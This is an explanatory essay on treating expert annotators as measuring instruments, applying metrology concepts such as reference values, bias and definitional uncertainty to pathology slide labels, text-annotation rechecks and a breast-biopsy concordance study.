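# Expert Annotators as a Stand-in for the Truth: Their Systematic Mistakes and How to Characterise Them as Measuring Instruments

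## What does it mean to use an expert's judgement as a true value?

In expert annotation, people with specialist training, such as doctors, lawyers or scientists, label cases, for example by marking whether a slide contains cancer or whether a contract clause limits liability. AI developers train systems on these labels and then score the systems against them, and medical researchers score new diagnostic tests in the same way. The score measures how often the system or test agrees with the expert. Treating it as the share of correct answers, as many readers do, is safe only if the expert was right. Experts do make mistakes, often in the same direction. Metrologists, who study measurement, have long had to work without access to true values, and their vocabulary fits this problem well.

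### A pathologist's label as the answer key

When breast cancer spreads, it tends to reach one particular lymph node first, the sentinel node. A surgeon removes that node, and a pathologist searches thin stained sections of it for tumour cells. In *1399 H&E-stained sentinel lymph node sections of breast cancer patients*, Litjens, Bandi and colleagues (2018) describe 1,399 such slides from five Dutch medical centres, which they digitised for two public competitions, CAMELYON16 and CAMELYON17. Each slide has a label for the largest metastasis (secondary tumour) on it: none, isolated tumour cells, micro-metastasis or macro-metastasis. Competing teams submitted their algorithms' answers for the test slides, and the organisers scored those answers against the reference labels.

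Those labels originally came from the hospitals' routine pathology reports. For the 399 slides of CAMELYON16, a laboratory technician and a clinical PhD student then outlined the tumours, and one of two expert breast pathologists inspected the outlines. For the 1,000 slides of CAMELYON17, a general pathologist went through every slide. Where the ordinary stain left the label unclear, the team looked at a neighbouring section stained for the protein cytokeratin to make the tumour cells stand out.

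The word "label" covers several things here. The quantity to be measured, which metrologists call the measurand, is the size class of the largest metastasis on the slide. Its *true value* is what a perfect measurement would give. A *reading* is what one pathologist reports on one occasion. The *reference value* is the label that the organisers accepted for comparison in place of the true value, and the *reference standard* is the procedure that produced it, from the hospital report to the second stain.

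The *International vocabulary of metrology* (2012), published by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), is the field's official dictionary. According to JCGM, a reference value can be a true value, which is unknown, or a conventional value, which is known. In the wording that NPL India reproduces, a conventional value is one that people attribute to a quantity by agreement, for a given purpose. A CAMELYON label is a conventional value because it is known: anyone can read it in a spreadsheet.

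The competition also showed how far a pathologist's reading can differ from the reference. Pathologists read the 129 test slides of CAMELYON16, and the organisers scored them like the algorithms, by the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen slide with tumour gets a higher suspicion rating than a randomly chosen slide without. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. Under a time limit, eleven pathologists averaged 0.810 and ranged from 0.738 to 0.884, according to *Value of Artificial Intelligence in Evaluating Lymph Node Metastases*. Without the limit, the AUC was 0.966, as *Emerging Technologies for Real‐Time Intraoperative Margin Assessment in Future Breast‐Conserving Surgery* reports, and the best algorithm reached 0.994. If any competent pathologist's reading were as good as the true value, all the pathologists would have scored close to 1.

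The reference also contained mistakes. Litjens and colleagues reviewed the slides on which the best algorithms disagreed with the labels, and corrected 3 of the 1,399 slides in the collection. That number is reassuring, but the search would have missed any slide on which pathologists and algorithms made the same mistake. Ling, Lei and colleagues (2025) later reviewed the whole collection in *Comprehensive Benchmark Dataset for Pathological Lymph Node Metastasis in Breast Cancer Sections*. They corrected further errors and removed 49 slides, most of them for treatment effects or poor image quality and four because they contained suspicious regions. They also placed eight CAMELYON16 slides in the class of isolated tumour cells, although Litjens and colleagues had meant to exclude slides with only such cells from that competition. The new labels are also expert readings, made by a mid-level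 pathologist and checked by a senior one.

### One unknowable value, or a set of them

Metrologists have two main accounts of what a true value is, and JCGM sets out both without preferring either.

In the *error approach*, a quantity has a single true value, which in practice nobody can know. The aim of measuring is to estimate it as closely as possible. The difference between the estimate and the true value is the error, which has a systematic part and a random part. For the slides, this means the largest metastasis has one correct class, and a pathologist who reports another class is wrong even if no one ever discovers the mistake.

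The *uncertainty approach* starts from the definition of the quantity. A definition contains only a finite amount of detail, so more than one value may be consistent with it. On this view, a measurement yields an interval of values that one can reasonably attribute to the quantity. Further information may narrow the interval, but not to a single value. JCGM calls the uncertainty that comes from the definition *definitional uncertainty*, and no measurement of the quantity, however refined, can have a smaller uncertainty than this.

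The size rules for metastases show where the two accounts differ. As Litjens and colleagues print them, a micro-metastasis is larger than 0.2 mm "and/or" contains more than 200 cells, up to a limit of 2 mm. Isolated tumour cells are single cells, or a cluster not larger than 0.2 mm "or" with fewer than 200 cells. Read literally, both rules cover a cluster 0.3 mm across that contains 150 cells. A better microscope would not settle which label is correct, because both are consistent with the definition until someone adds a further rule. For a metastasis 6 mm across, the ambiguity at the lower boundary makes no difference, so one may speak of a single true value. JCGM allows for this by calling the true value "essentially unique" wherever definitional uncertainty is negligible.

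Even an essentially unique true value cannot be known. An annotation in JCGM's *[VIM3] 2.11 true quantity value* gives two reasons: the model behind the measurement may be incorrect, and someone may have made a mistake in carrying out the measurement. For a slide label, the model includes the assumption that tumour cells are visible in the stain, which may be wrong, and the pathologist may have skipped a corner of the slide.

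Labelling something with a size class is a measurement, since size classes have an order and JCGM counts ordered properties as quantities. The case is weaker for unordered classes, such as tissue types or species. ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026), the draft fourth edition of the same dictionary, has a new chapter for these. One "examines" such a property instead of measuring it, but the chapter has its own entries for reference values, uncertainty and calibration. Voting on the draft closed in July 2026. The minutes of JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026) record that a workshop on artificial intelligence had stressed the relevance of uncertainty in AI classification, so metrologists now see labels as part of their field.

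Welty, Paritosh and Aroyo (2019) proposed treating labelled benchmarks in this way in *Metrology for AI*, using a word-similarity dataset as their test case. They write that employing experts is the most common way to approach a true value when people supply the labels. They grant that experts provide extremely useful information in specialist areas such as medicine and law. But experts make mistakes, and so "even expert-crowd powered instruments must be analyzed and characterized". An *expert-crowd instrument* is a group of experts together with their guidelines, interface and rule for combining answers. To *characterise* it is to measure and report its properties, such as bias and precision, as a manufacturer would for a set of scales.

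Welty and colleagues go a step further. Since the true value is unknowable, they argue, accuracy is not a number at all, and computing it against a majority vote or a mean is not metrologically valid. As a rule about the word "accuracy" this is stricter than it needs to be. The vocabulary's third edition defines error as the measured value minus a *reference* value, as slides hosted by IMEKO, an international measurement confederation, set out, and the draft fourth edition phrases accuracy in terms of reference values as well. A team may therefore report an error rate against expert labels, provided that it names the reference standard and says how good it is. For a system's output s, a reference value r and a true value t,

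s − r = (s − t) − (r − t).

When an expert's judgement is used as the true value, the observed error is the system's own error minus the error in the expert's judgement. Calling the observed error "the system's error" assumes that the expert's judgement has no error.

### Systematic error, random error and ambiguity

*Systematic error* is the component of error that, on repetition, "remains constant or varies in a predictable manner" (JCGM). *Random error* varies unpredictably from one judgement to the next. In an invented example, a metastasis is truly 2.2 mm across, above the 2 mm boundary for a macro-metastasis. Two experts each measure it five times, without remembering their earlier answers.

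| | Five readings (mm) | Mean | Mean minus true value | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 1.8, 1.9, 1.9, 2.0, 1.9 | 1.9 | −0.3 | 0.07 |
| Expert B | 1.8, 2.6, 2.3, 1.9, 2.4 | 2.2 | 0.0 | 0.34 |

Expert A looks like the better instrument, because the readings hardly move. Yet all five put the tumour in the wrong class. Expert B is erratic, gets the class right three times out of five, and has a mean that lands on the true value. Suppose that the table shows each expert's lasting habits, with bias b and standard deviation σ, and that the random errors are independent. The expected squared error of the mean of n readings is then

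b² + σ²/n.

For five readings, this gives about 0.091 for A and 0.023 for B, and for a hundred readings, 0.090 for A and 0.001 for B. Averaging reduces the random error but not the bias. This is also true of averaging over many experts who all share A's bias.

Errors in non-numeric labels can also be systematic or random. If a pathologist tends to overlook small tumours, the errors are systematic, because they run in one direction and can be predicted from the size of the tumour. *Weakly supervised artificial intelligence for multi-cancer detection of lymph node metastasis* describes the pathologist's assessment as the conventional gold standard for cancer diagnosis, but also as prone to false negatives in finding lymph node metastases. A wrong label caused by a slip of the mouse, by contrast, is a random error. JCGM defines *bias* as the estimate of a systematic error, and anyone who has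 that estimate can correct for the error. Making the estimate requires a reference that does not have the same fault.

When a question is *ambiguous*, it has no single answer, and two experts may differ without either being mistaken. *An interpretable machine learning system for colorectal cancer diagnosis from pathology slides* (2023) describes both ambiguity and labelling mistakes in one dataset. Pathologists grade dysplasia, an abnormal growth of tissue, as low or high, and some borderline cases will look low-grade to some of them and high-grade to others. They also mislabel some slides, because it gets harder to apply their criteria consistently as the number of slides grows. A second look can correct the mislabelled slides, but it does little for the borderline ones because the boundary between the grades is itself vague.

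The vagueness is greater when the concept is in dispute. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2024) uses "demeaning text" as an example. It separates the background concept, everything that people might understand by the phrase, from the systematised concept, one explicit formulation of it. Annotators who receive only the background concept have to rely on their own understandings, which may contradict each other. Wallach and colleagues point out that contested concepts have no directly observable labels that everyone accepts. An expert can be wrong about whether a sentence fits the chosen formulation. Calling labels "errors" because they follow a rejected formulation confuses this kind of mistake with the separate debate over which formulation is right.

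One can often tell the cases apart by having the experts annotate the same material again. If an expert gives a different answer on a second, blind reading, the difference is due to random error. If two experts each repeat their own answer, one of them may have a bias, or the guidelines may allow both answers, so each should be asked which rule they applied. The scoring method should depend on the cause of the disagreement. *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (2025) recommends measures with a built-in tolerance where the annotation is known to be vague, such as a time window around the transition between two phases of an operation, and warns against interpreting deviations inside that window as clinically meaningful errors.

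### What agreement between experts measures

Most teams that check their experts at all check them against each other, and report an *agreement coefficient*. The best known is Cohen's kappa, for two raters. It compares the share of cases on which they agree, p_o, with the share on which they would agree by chance, p_e, if each kept their own rate of "yes" answers but handed them out blindly:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

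A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance-level agreement. Suppose two pathologists each read the same 100 slides.

| | B: metastasis | B: none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: metastasis** | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| **A: none** | 10 | 65 | 75 |
| **Total** | 30 | 70 | 100 |

They agree on 85 slides, so p_o = 0.85. By chance, both would say "metastasis" on 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.075 of the slides and "none" on 0.75 × 0.70 = 0.525, so p_e = 0.60. Kappa is (0.85 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.625. Krippendorff's alpha generalises this to 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, which lets it handle any number of raters, missing answers, and scales on which some disagreements are larger than others.

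Kappa depends on the mix of cases as well as on the experts. If metastases were rarer, the pathologists might still disagree on 15 slides but agree on 3 positive and 82 negative ones. They would still agree 85% of the time, but chance agreement would rise to 0.81 and kappa would fall to 0.21. Chance agreement also rose in a real annotation project, reported in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026). Two people judged whether AI agents had complied with a written policy in 120 episodes, met once to align their criteria, and then judged compliance again separately. Both answered "compliant" more often the second time, which raised chance agreement.

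A larger limitation is that coefficients of this kind are calculated without the true value. Suppose that 30 of the 100 slides contain metastases, but on ten of these the metastases are so small that the ordinary stain hardly shows them. Both pathologists find the same 20 and miss the same ten. They agree on every slide, so kappa equals 1, yet ten slides are labelled wrongly. An algorithm that found all 30 would be scored against those labels as having ten false positives.

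We learn more from disagreement than from agreement, at least when a yes-or-no question has one right answer, because exactly one of the two pathologists is wrong on every slide where they differ. The 15 disagreements in the table therefore guarantee 15 wrong readings out of 200, an average error rate of at least 7.5%. On the other 85 slides, the pathologists could both be right every time or both be wrong every time, so the table alone is consistent with an average error rate anywhere from 7.5% to 92.5%. Nobody believes trained pathologists are wrong 92.5% of the time, but our reason for rejecting that figure comes from outside the table.

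A high agreement coefficient for a whole collection can also hide errors concentrated in a few categories. In *A multi-task and explainable swin transformer framework for cross-scale computational pathology*, two pathologists reviewed 1,555 images from a public collection of stomach-cancer tissue, and kappa between their judgement and the original labels was 0.82, which most people would call good. Yet the pathologists consistently judged some images labelled "stroma" (supporting tissue) to be mucus, and mismatches were more frequent in a few tissue types than in the rest.

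### What else a label can be checked against

How much we can learn about an expert's errors depends on whether the task allows any check other than another expert's judgement. *The Measurement Revolution?* (2026) lists scientific instruments, administrative data and theoretical predictions, alongside human labels, as sources of evidence for a measurement. The practical options for expert labels are:

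| Check available | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A later outcome | The cancer returns, or does not | It comes late, and treatment changes it |
| A better test | A second stain on the same tissue | It has errors of its own |
| A known construction | A test case with a planted answer | It may not resemble ordinary cases |
| Only other experts | The grade of a borderline growth | Shared errors stay hidden |

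A later outcome is an attractive reference because it does not rely on the expert's opinion. But it may measure something related to what the expert judged, not the same thing. Whether a patient's cancer returns depends on more than whether one slide contained tumour cells. A positive label may also lead to radiotherapy, and if the patient then stays well, that does not show that the pathologist was wrong.

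A better test can come closer to the measurand. Dutch hospitals have to apply the cytokeratin stain whenever the ordinary stain shows no metastasis, so CAMELYON's negative labels are based on more than one examination. A person still has to read the stained slide. Litjens and colleagues argue that pathologists make few mistakes with the cytokeratin stain, but concede that they can still miss metastases.

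With a known construction, the person who made the case knows the answer. For example, an engineer casts a 2.2 mm bead into a block for a scanner, or an editor plants an error in a contract. Such *seed cases* directly measure an expert's error rate on similar cases. A rule can also settle some questions outright. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) gives the example that a program can verify whether a text is valid JSON, a data format. For features such as harmfulness or tone, the guide recommends several human raters, because raters often disagree and have biases.

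Harmfulness, tone and the grade of a borderline growth belong in the last row of the table, where the reference value can only be a conventional one. A team can report how well its experts agree and how they reached their labels, but it has no independent way to find a mistake they all make. A single dataset may contain labels from more than one row. On a CAMELYON slide, the second stain can help show whether tumour cells are present. The stain will also clearly show the cells in the 0.3 mm cluster of 150, but the pathologists will still have to agree on what to call them.

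## What do rechecks of expert-annotated text find?

Experts who annotate text mark things in sentences, such as a company's name, an event, or a claim that a drug treats a disease. No laboratory test can show whether they were right, so the only available check is usually another reader. Researchers can give the same sentences to other people, look for places where the annotators labelled the same word differently, or go through the labels again and correct them.

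Early users of online labour compared experts with other readers to find out whether cheap workers could replace the experts. In 2008, Snow and colleagues pooled the answers of a *crowd* (people who do small paid tasks online) and showed that the results resembled linguists' labels. Welty and colleagues point out that presenting the linguists' labels as the truth meant assuming they contained no mistakes, which the linguists had never really claimed. Such a comparison counts every difference against the crowd, even where the linguist was wrong.

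Welty and colleagues cite four studies for their claim that experts make mistakes, and a fifth for the need to characterise groups of experts. All five deal with text. Aroyo co-authored four of them, so they are not wholly independent of the claim. The studies leave little doubt that expert labels contain mistakes, but it is harder to tell how many, because ambiguous sentences or guidelines could also explain many of the differences.

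### Putting the same sentences to a crowd

*Exposing ambiguities in a relation-extraction gold standard with crowdsourcing* (Li, Good and Su, 2015) rechecked part of the EU-ADR corpus, a set of 300 abstracts of medical papers. Three experts had marked relationships between drugs, genes and diseases in each abstract, and the published version includes only those that at least two of them marked. A relationship could be positive, speculative, negative (the sentence states that there is none) or false (the sentence mentions both things without relating them).

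Li and colleagues picked 60 of the 244 drug-disease sentences at random and had ten online workers label each one. They admitted only workers who got at least seven of ten test questions right, which 32 of the 168 applicants did. They weighted each vote by the worker's accuracy on the test.

The crowd's answer matched the experts' on 43 of the 60 sentences, including all 20 on which the three experts had agreed and 23 of the 40 on which only two had. The crowd therefore disagreed with the published label only where one of the experts had too. Li and colleagues conclude that some sentences are difficult for experts and crowd alike. Their recheck found no sentence that all three experts had mislabelled in the same way, but it would have missed any where the crowd made the same mistake.

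The 17 mismatches had several causes. One sentence linked a combination of two drugs to blood clots, and the guidelines did not explain how to label each drug separately. In another, someone had marked the enzyme cyclooxygenase as the drug, when the drug was an inhibitor of that enzyme. Li and colleagues think the experts' label was "simply incorrect" for only some of the sentences. Their example is a sentence reporting a suggestion that taking benzodiazepines during pregnancy contributes to malformations such as orofacial clefts. The experts labelled the relationship false and the crowd called it speculative, which looks like the better answer. Li and colleagues do not count how many mismatches had each cause, so 17 out of 60 is the rate of disagreement, not the experts' error rate.

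The corpus's creators also shared the experts' original answers, which users of a corpus rarely see. At least two experts had supported 298 drug-disease annotations, but 51 of these (17%) are missing from the published version, presumably because a final round of revision removed them. Across the corpus, each annotator's agreement with the final version was only 42.5%, or 74.7% if one ignores disagreements about which words name the drug, gene or disease.

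### Turning disagreement into a score

Li and colleagues recommend publishing the level of agreement for each label. Aroyo, Welty and others had built a whole method, CrowdTruth, on a similar idea. Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth*, describe how it works. Suppose that workers pick the relations that a sentence expresses from a list, and that v_i workers pick option i. The score of option r is

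score(r) = v_r / √(Σ v_i²).

This is the cosine of the angle between the actual votes and the votes there would be if everyone picked only r. In one medical sentence, ten workers chose "cause", two chose "symptom", and three other options got one vote each. "Cause" scores 10/√107, or about 0.97. In another sentence, seven chose "diagnose", three "treat", three "associated with", and two other options got one vote each. "Diagnose" scores 0.84 and "treat" 0.36. Keeping only the option with the most votes would give each sentence a single label and lose the fact that the second was less clear.

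CrowdTruth also rates workers by how closely their answers match everyone else's, and removes those who consistently disagree. This is a sensible way to catch people who click at random, but like the statistical models that infer each annotator's error rate, it uses only the pattern of answers. If most workers misread a sentence in the same way, the wrong option gets a high score and the few who read it correctly get lower ratings.

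### Medical students who knew too much

*Crowdsourcing Ground Truth for Medical Relation Extraction* (Dumitrache, Aroyo and Welty, 2016) used these scores to compare a crowd with medical experts on 975 sentences. A program had selected the sentences from medical abstracts because each contained two terms that a medical database lists as related. The annotators had to decide whether the sentence itself expressed the relation, for example that one condition causes another or that a drug treats a disease. The experts were third-year medical students at American universities who had just taken their licensing exam. One student labelled each sentence for about $2.00, while fifteen crowd workers labelled the same sentence for $0.66 in total.

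Where the student and the crowd agreed, the researchers accepted the label as correct. Where the two differed, the research team decided, and it dropped 32 "cause" sentences and 15 "treat" sentences on which it could not reach a decision. It then scored both groups by F1, a common measure in language processing. *Precision* (P) is the share of the annotator's positive labels that are correct, *recall* (R) is the share of the true positives that the annotator found, and

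F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

The students scored 0.844 for "cause" and 0.912 for "treat", and the crowd scored 0.907 and 0.966. Only the difference for "treat" was statistically significant. (Dumitrache and colleagues print p = 0.002, but the test statistic they give, 5.127, corresponds to about 0.02.)

The comparison favours the crowd in several ways. It sets fifteen people against one, and Dumitrache and colleagues write that asking several experts per sentence would have been better. The crowd's labels also depend on the score above which a relation counts as present. The team chose the cut-off at which the crowd agreed most with the students, and the crowd also scored highest at that cut-off. The people who settled the disputes had also developed the crowd method. However, a single randomly chosen worker did slightly better than the student on "treat", though Dumitrache and colleagues consider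 that difference too small to support a conclusion.

The kind of mistake matters more here than the totals. The students tended to see a relation in a sentence because they knew that it held in reality. For example, they chose "cause" for a sentence that says only that someone was the first to describe the relation between haemophilia and haemophilic arthropathy, a joint disease. Haemophilia does cause the joint disease, but the sentence does not say so. This systematic error comes from the experts' training, so a second medical student might well repeat it. The workers made a different mistake. In a sentence about flu treatments "such as antivirals and antibiotics", some of them chose "treats" for the relation between antivirals and antibiotics.

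The students would probably make this error less often in ordinary text, because the program had chosen every sentence for them on the basis that it contained two terms known to be related. The question format may also have encouraged the error, since the students were asked to confirm or reject a relation the program proposed, whereas the workers chose from a list of 14 options.

### Words labelled in one place and missed in another

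Inconsistent labels can be found without a second reader. In *Resource Interoperability for Sustainable Benchmarking*, van Son, Inel and colleagues looked at collections of text in which annotators had marked events, meaning words for something that happens, such as "embargo" or "said". For each word marked at least once, they counted how often it also appeared unmarked. In the collection for TempEval-3, a 2013 competition for programs that find events and times in text, the annotators marked "decision" 45 times out of 53, "embargo" 7 times out of 13, and "said" 993 times out of 1,006. About a third of the distinct event words in that collection were left unmarked at least once, as were 43% of those in the largest collection, PropBank/NomBank.

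Some of this is deliberate, because under the TempEval-3 guidelines, annotators must never mark generic events. A sentence about embargoes in general should therefore contain no label. For one group of multi-word phrases, van Son and colleagues write that it is not easy to tell real differences in meaning from inconsistencies. But the PropBank/NomBank annotators clearly made mistakes with "back off". They did not recognise it as a phrase in five places, and in three of these they gave it the wrong meaning. For example, in a sentence about gold producers who back off from a rising market, they chose the sense "move backwards".

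Labels for named entities, the names of people, places and organisations, show a similar mixture. The reference labels for two competitions on this task, held in 2015 and 2016, cover 156 Wikipedia sentences. They contain slips, such as an organisation called "Sheffiel". A city followed by its country was also labelled as one place in 2015 but as two in 2016, so a program that followed the 2015 rule would lose points in 2016 without having become any worse.

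Inel and Aroyo (2019) turned such observations into a procedure in *Validation Methodology for Expert-Annotated Datasets*. They applied it to both parts of the TempEval-3 data, the 256-document "Gold" part for developing programs and the 20-document "Platinum" part for testing them. They call the annotators experts but do not describe the annotators' training.

Their consistency tests compare the labels with each other and with the guidelines. "Tenure" is labelled an event in Gold and a time expression in Platinum. Platinum also has three events made up of numerals, such as "400 million", which the latest guidelines rule out.

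Inel and Aroyo's completeness tests look for missed labels. In Platinum, 74 of the 537 distinct words marked as events also appear unmarked elsewhere, which they give as 13.85%. When they counted forms such as "say" and "said" as one lemma (dictionary form), the figure was 90 out of 440, which they give as 20.59%. The annotators marked the noun "apology" in one of six places and the verb "keep" in one of nine. They also did not mark years such as "1953" as time expressions. Many sentences without any marked event contained verbs that the annotators had marked elsewhere.

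Neither percentage is an error rate, because inconsistent marking can be correct. "Charge" is marked as an event in one of its five occurrences, but it can mean an accusation in one sentence and a fee in another. The figures also depend on the amount of text, since a longer collection gives each word more chances to appear both marked and unmarked. This may partly explain why the share of inconsistent words is about 34% in Gold and 14% in Platinum. The tests also cannot detect a word that the annotators got wrong every time. They are best used to list places to reread.

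### Training and testing a program on crowd labels

After pilot experiments on 50 sentences, Inel and Aroyo had online crowd workers reread 4,202 expert-annotated sentences and label the events. Each worker saw a sentence and a list of candidate events, ticked the valid ones, gave a reason, and highlighted any event missing from the list. They assigned 15 workers to each sentence because in the pilots the crowd's agreement with the experts stopped changing at about that number. The event task and a smaller task on time expressions cost $3,112 in total.

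Each candidate then received a score between 0 and 1, the share of workers who ticked it, weighted by worker quality:

score = (sum of quality ratings of workers who ticked it) / (sum of quality ratings of all workers on the sentence).

If nine of fifteen equally rated workers tick a word, it scores 0.60. If the other six are rated half as highly as those nine, it scores 9/(9 + 3) = 0.75. As in the other CrowdTruth scores, a worker's quality rating depends on how much they agree with the other workers. Inel and Aroyo accepted every event above a cut-off and tried cut-offs in steps of 0.05. At the best cut-off, 0.60, the crowd's events matched the experts' with an F1 of 0.81.

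They then trained ClearTK, an existing program, on the Gold documents and tested it on the Platinum documents, using either expert or crowd labels at each stage.

| Labels for training | Labels for testing | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | Expert | 0.788 |
| Expert | Crowd | up to about 0.83 |
| Crowd | Expert | about 0.77 |
| Crowd | Crowd | up to 0.830 |

Inel and Aroyo conclude that the crowd labels events more consistently, while the experts miss valid ones. The best evidence is in the second row, where a program trained on expert labels agreed better with the crowd's test labels than with the experts'. Random slips in the experts' test labels would explain this, because slips lower any program's score and pooling labels from fifteen people averages many of them out.

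But a higher score does not prove that the labels are more accurate, because labels that follow a simple pattern are easier to predict whether or not the pattern is right. If a set of labels marked every verb, and no other word, as an event, a program that recognises verbs would score close to 1 on it, although many of the labels would be wrong. A cut-off of 0.60 may have a similar effect, because it keeps the events that most workers noticed, and these are probably also easier for a program to find.

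The crowd's labels were not independent of the experts or of the program either. The workers' list of candidates included the words that the experts had marked and words that the programs in the competition, including ClearTK, had proposed. Some candidates were therefore probably on the list because ClearTK had suggested them, and people may accept a suggestion that they would not have thought of themselves.

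Whenever Inel and Aroyo used the same cut-off for training and testing, the crowd-trained program's F1 was between 0.797 and 0.828, always above the expert figure of 0.788, so the gain does not depend on picking one favourable cut-off. Across all the combinations of training and testing cut-offs they print, F1 ranges from 0.596 to 0.830, and their headline improvement of "at least 5.3%" compares the best combination with the expert figure. To find out whether the gain reflects better labels or easier ones, someone would have to judge the words on which the crowd and the experts differ, without knowing who had marked them.

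### Counting corrections to the expert labels

Experts do much better in a later study, *NOISEBENCH* (Merdjanovska, Aynetdinov and Akbik, 2024). It used part of CoNLL-03, a well-known collection of news articles with labels for named entities. Other researchers had changed 7% of the original labels with the help of software and published the corrected version in 2023. Merdjanovska and colleagues took this version as the reference and compared several older sets of labels with it on 5,885 sentences. They define noise as 100 minus the F1 score in per cent.

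| Labels | Noise | Most common error |
|---|---|---|
| Original experts | 5.5% | Wrong type of entity (74% of errors) |
| Crowd, best possible selection | 15.3% | Missed entity (60%) |
| Crowd, majority vote | 36.6% | Missed entity (62%) |

The crowd labels came from 47 workers. For the version with 15.3% noise, Merdjanovska and colleagues used the correct label if at least one worker had given it, and the most common label otherwise. No real project could do this, because it would need to know the correct labels already. Even with this advantage, the crowd labels had almost three times as much noise as the expert labels.

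The reference somewhat favours the experts because it is a corrected version of their own labels. Where the correctors overlooked a mistake, the experts are marked right and a worker who gave the correct label is marked wrong. The tasks also differ. Most of the crowd's errors here were missed names, and names are harder to miss when workers have a list of candidates like the one Inel and Aroyo provided. The two results are compatible because a crowd may do well at checking candidates and badly at finding names. Neither result justifies a general ranking of crowds and experts.

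Merdjanovska and colleagues also provide evidence that the experts' errors followed a pattern. They trained a program on the corrected labels, and it reached an F1 of 94.0% on corrected test sentences. When they trained it on the experts' original labels, it reached only 89.8%. They then made an artificial set with a similar amount of noise (5.9%) by changing labels at random, while matching how often the experts had confused one type with another. The program trained on this set scored 93.7%, almost as high as with the corrected labels. The scattered errors had little effect on the program, but it learned and repeated the experts' real ones.

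Part of the pattern may arise because the correctors and the original annotators followed different rules. For example, if the annotators labelled sports teams named after cities as places and the correctors labelled them as organisations, every such team would count as a type error by the experts.

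## How often are medical experts wrong, and in what direction?

Medicine offers more ways to check an expert than text annotation does. Researchers can compare one doctor's reading with another's, wait to see what happens to the patient, or ask the patient. Comparing doctors is easiest and shows how often they disagree, but the other two checks can also show who was wrong.

### Breast biopsies and a panel of three

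In *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens*, Elmore, Longton and colleagues (2015) tested 115 practising pathologists from eight US states on breast biopsies, which are small tissue samples examined for cancer. Each pathologist read one slide from each of 60 biopsies, drawn from a set of 240, for a total of 6,900 readings. The researchers sorted the diagnoses into four categories of increasing seriousness: benign without atypia, atypia (abnormal-looking cells that raise the risk of later cancer), ductal carcinoma in situ or DCIS (cancerous-looking cells still confined to the milk ducts), and invasive carcinoma.

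A panel of three internationally recognised specialists set the reference diagnoses. They read all 240 slides independently, gave the same diagnosis on 180, and discussed the other 60 until they agreed. The 115 pathologists matched the panel's final diagnosis in 75.3% of their readings. Elmore and colleagues call a reading an over-interpretation if it was more serious than the panel's diagnosis, and an under-interpretation if less serious.

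| Panel's diagnosis | Readings | Same category | Over-interpreted | Under-interpreted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign without atypia | 2,070 | 87% | 13% | not possible |
| Atypia | 2,070 | 48% | 17% | 35% |
| DCIS | 2,097 | 84% | 3% | 13% |
| Invasive carcinoma | 663 | 96% | not possible | 4% |

Atypia is clearly the hardest category. Pathologists did far better on DCIS, even though it too has a neighbouring category on each side and so can be misread in two directions. The rates imply that about 15% of all readings were under-interpretations and 10% were over-interpretations.

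Pathologists who saw fewer than five breast cases a week matched the panel 72% of the time, compared with 80% for those who saw twenty or more. The pathologists also had some sense of when they might be wrong. They matched the panel in 63% of the readings where they wanted a second opinion and in 82% of the other readings.

The panel members' own first readings agreed with their later consensus 90.3% of the time, but only 80% for atypia. Comparing that 90.3% with the other pathologists' 75.3% would be unfair, because each member's reading helped determine the consensus. If every slide has one right answer, at least one of the three specialists was wrong on each of the 60 slides on which they disagreed, so their average error rate was at least 8%. On one slide, two of the three at first missed a tiny area of invasive cancer that the panel confirmed when it met, so a majority vote of their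 first readings would have labelled the slide DCIS.

### The pathologists' objections

Newspapers and broadcasters reported that as many as one in four biopsies were misdiagnosed, and many pathologists were angry. Steve Halasey moderated a discussion of the study among three pathologists for CLP, a laboratory trade magazine. Two worked for diagnostics companies, and all three thought the study misrepresented their profession.

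Critics complained that the test set contained too many difficult cases. Atypia made up 30% of it, but only 4–10% of breast biopsies in practice. Elmore and colleagues had included the extra cases to estimate the rates for atypia and DCIS more precisely. In an interview, *Pathologists Often Disagree On Atypia or DCIS in Breast Biopsies*, Elmore (2016) agreed that the "one in four" reports were inaccurate. Elmore's team had by then recalculated the results for the mix of biopsies that American women have, and estimated that a panel would confirm about 92 of every 100 diagnoses. A letter in CAP Today's *Breast pathology study* also pointed out that calculating the overall accuracy requires this correction.

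The correction also reverses the direction of the errors. Under-interpretation was more common in the test set, but over-interpretation is more common in the recalculated figures (4.6% against 3.2%). This is because most real biopsies are benign, and a pathologist can only misread a benign slide as something worse. For the same reason, a panel would downgrade more than half of the biopsies that a pathologist first calls atypia. The overall error rate, and even its direction, therefore depends on the mix of cases as well as on the experts.

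The objection applies less to the 48% for atypia. Elmore and colleagues drew the slides at random within each diagnosis, though they favoured younger women and women with dense breasts. About three quarters of the participants who answered a later question said they often or always saw cases like these in their own practice.

Another complaint was that the participants had only one slide and could not consult anyone. As one pathologist put it in CAP Today, "This is not how we practice pathology." A pathologist in a hospital can order more stains or show the case to a colleague. Elmore and colleagues accept this limitation, but the panel members had read the same single slides, although they could discuss them. The study measures how one pathologist reads one slide, not how often a hospital's final diagnoses are wrong.

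In Halasey's discussion, David Dabbs, a professor of pathology, pointed out that pathologists are often deliberately cautious about diagnosing low-grade DCIS from a core biopsy, a thin sample taken with a needle. If they call it atypia instead, a surgeon will remove the whole lesion, and they can then examine it on many slides before anyone decides on radiotherapy. Some of the 13% of DCIS readings that fell below the panel's diagnosis may therefore be deliberate choices about the patient's next step. Elmore and colleagues had not told participants whether to take treatment into account. In a dataset, such a reading is still a wrong label for what is on the slide, and the error is systematic. Clear instructions might remove it, but more training in recognising DCIS would not.

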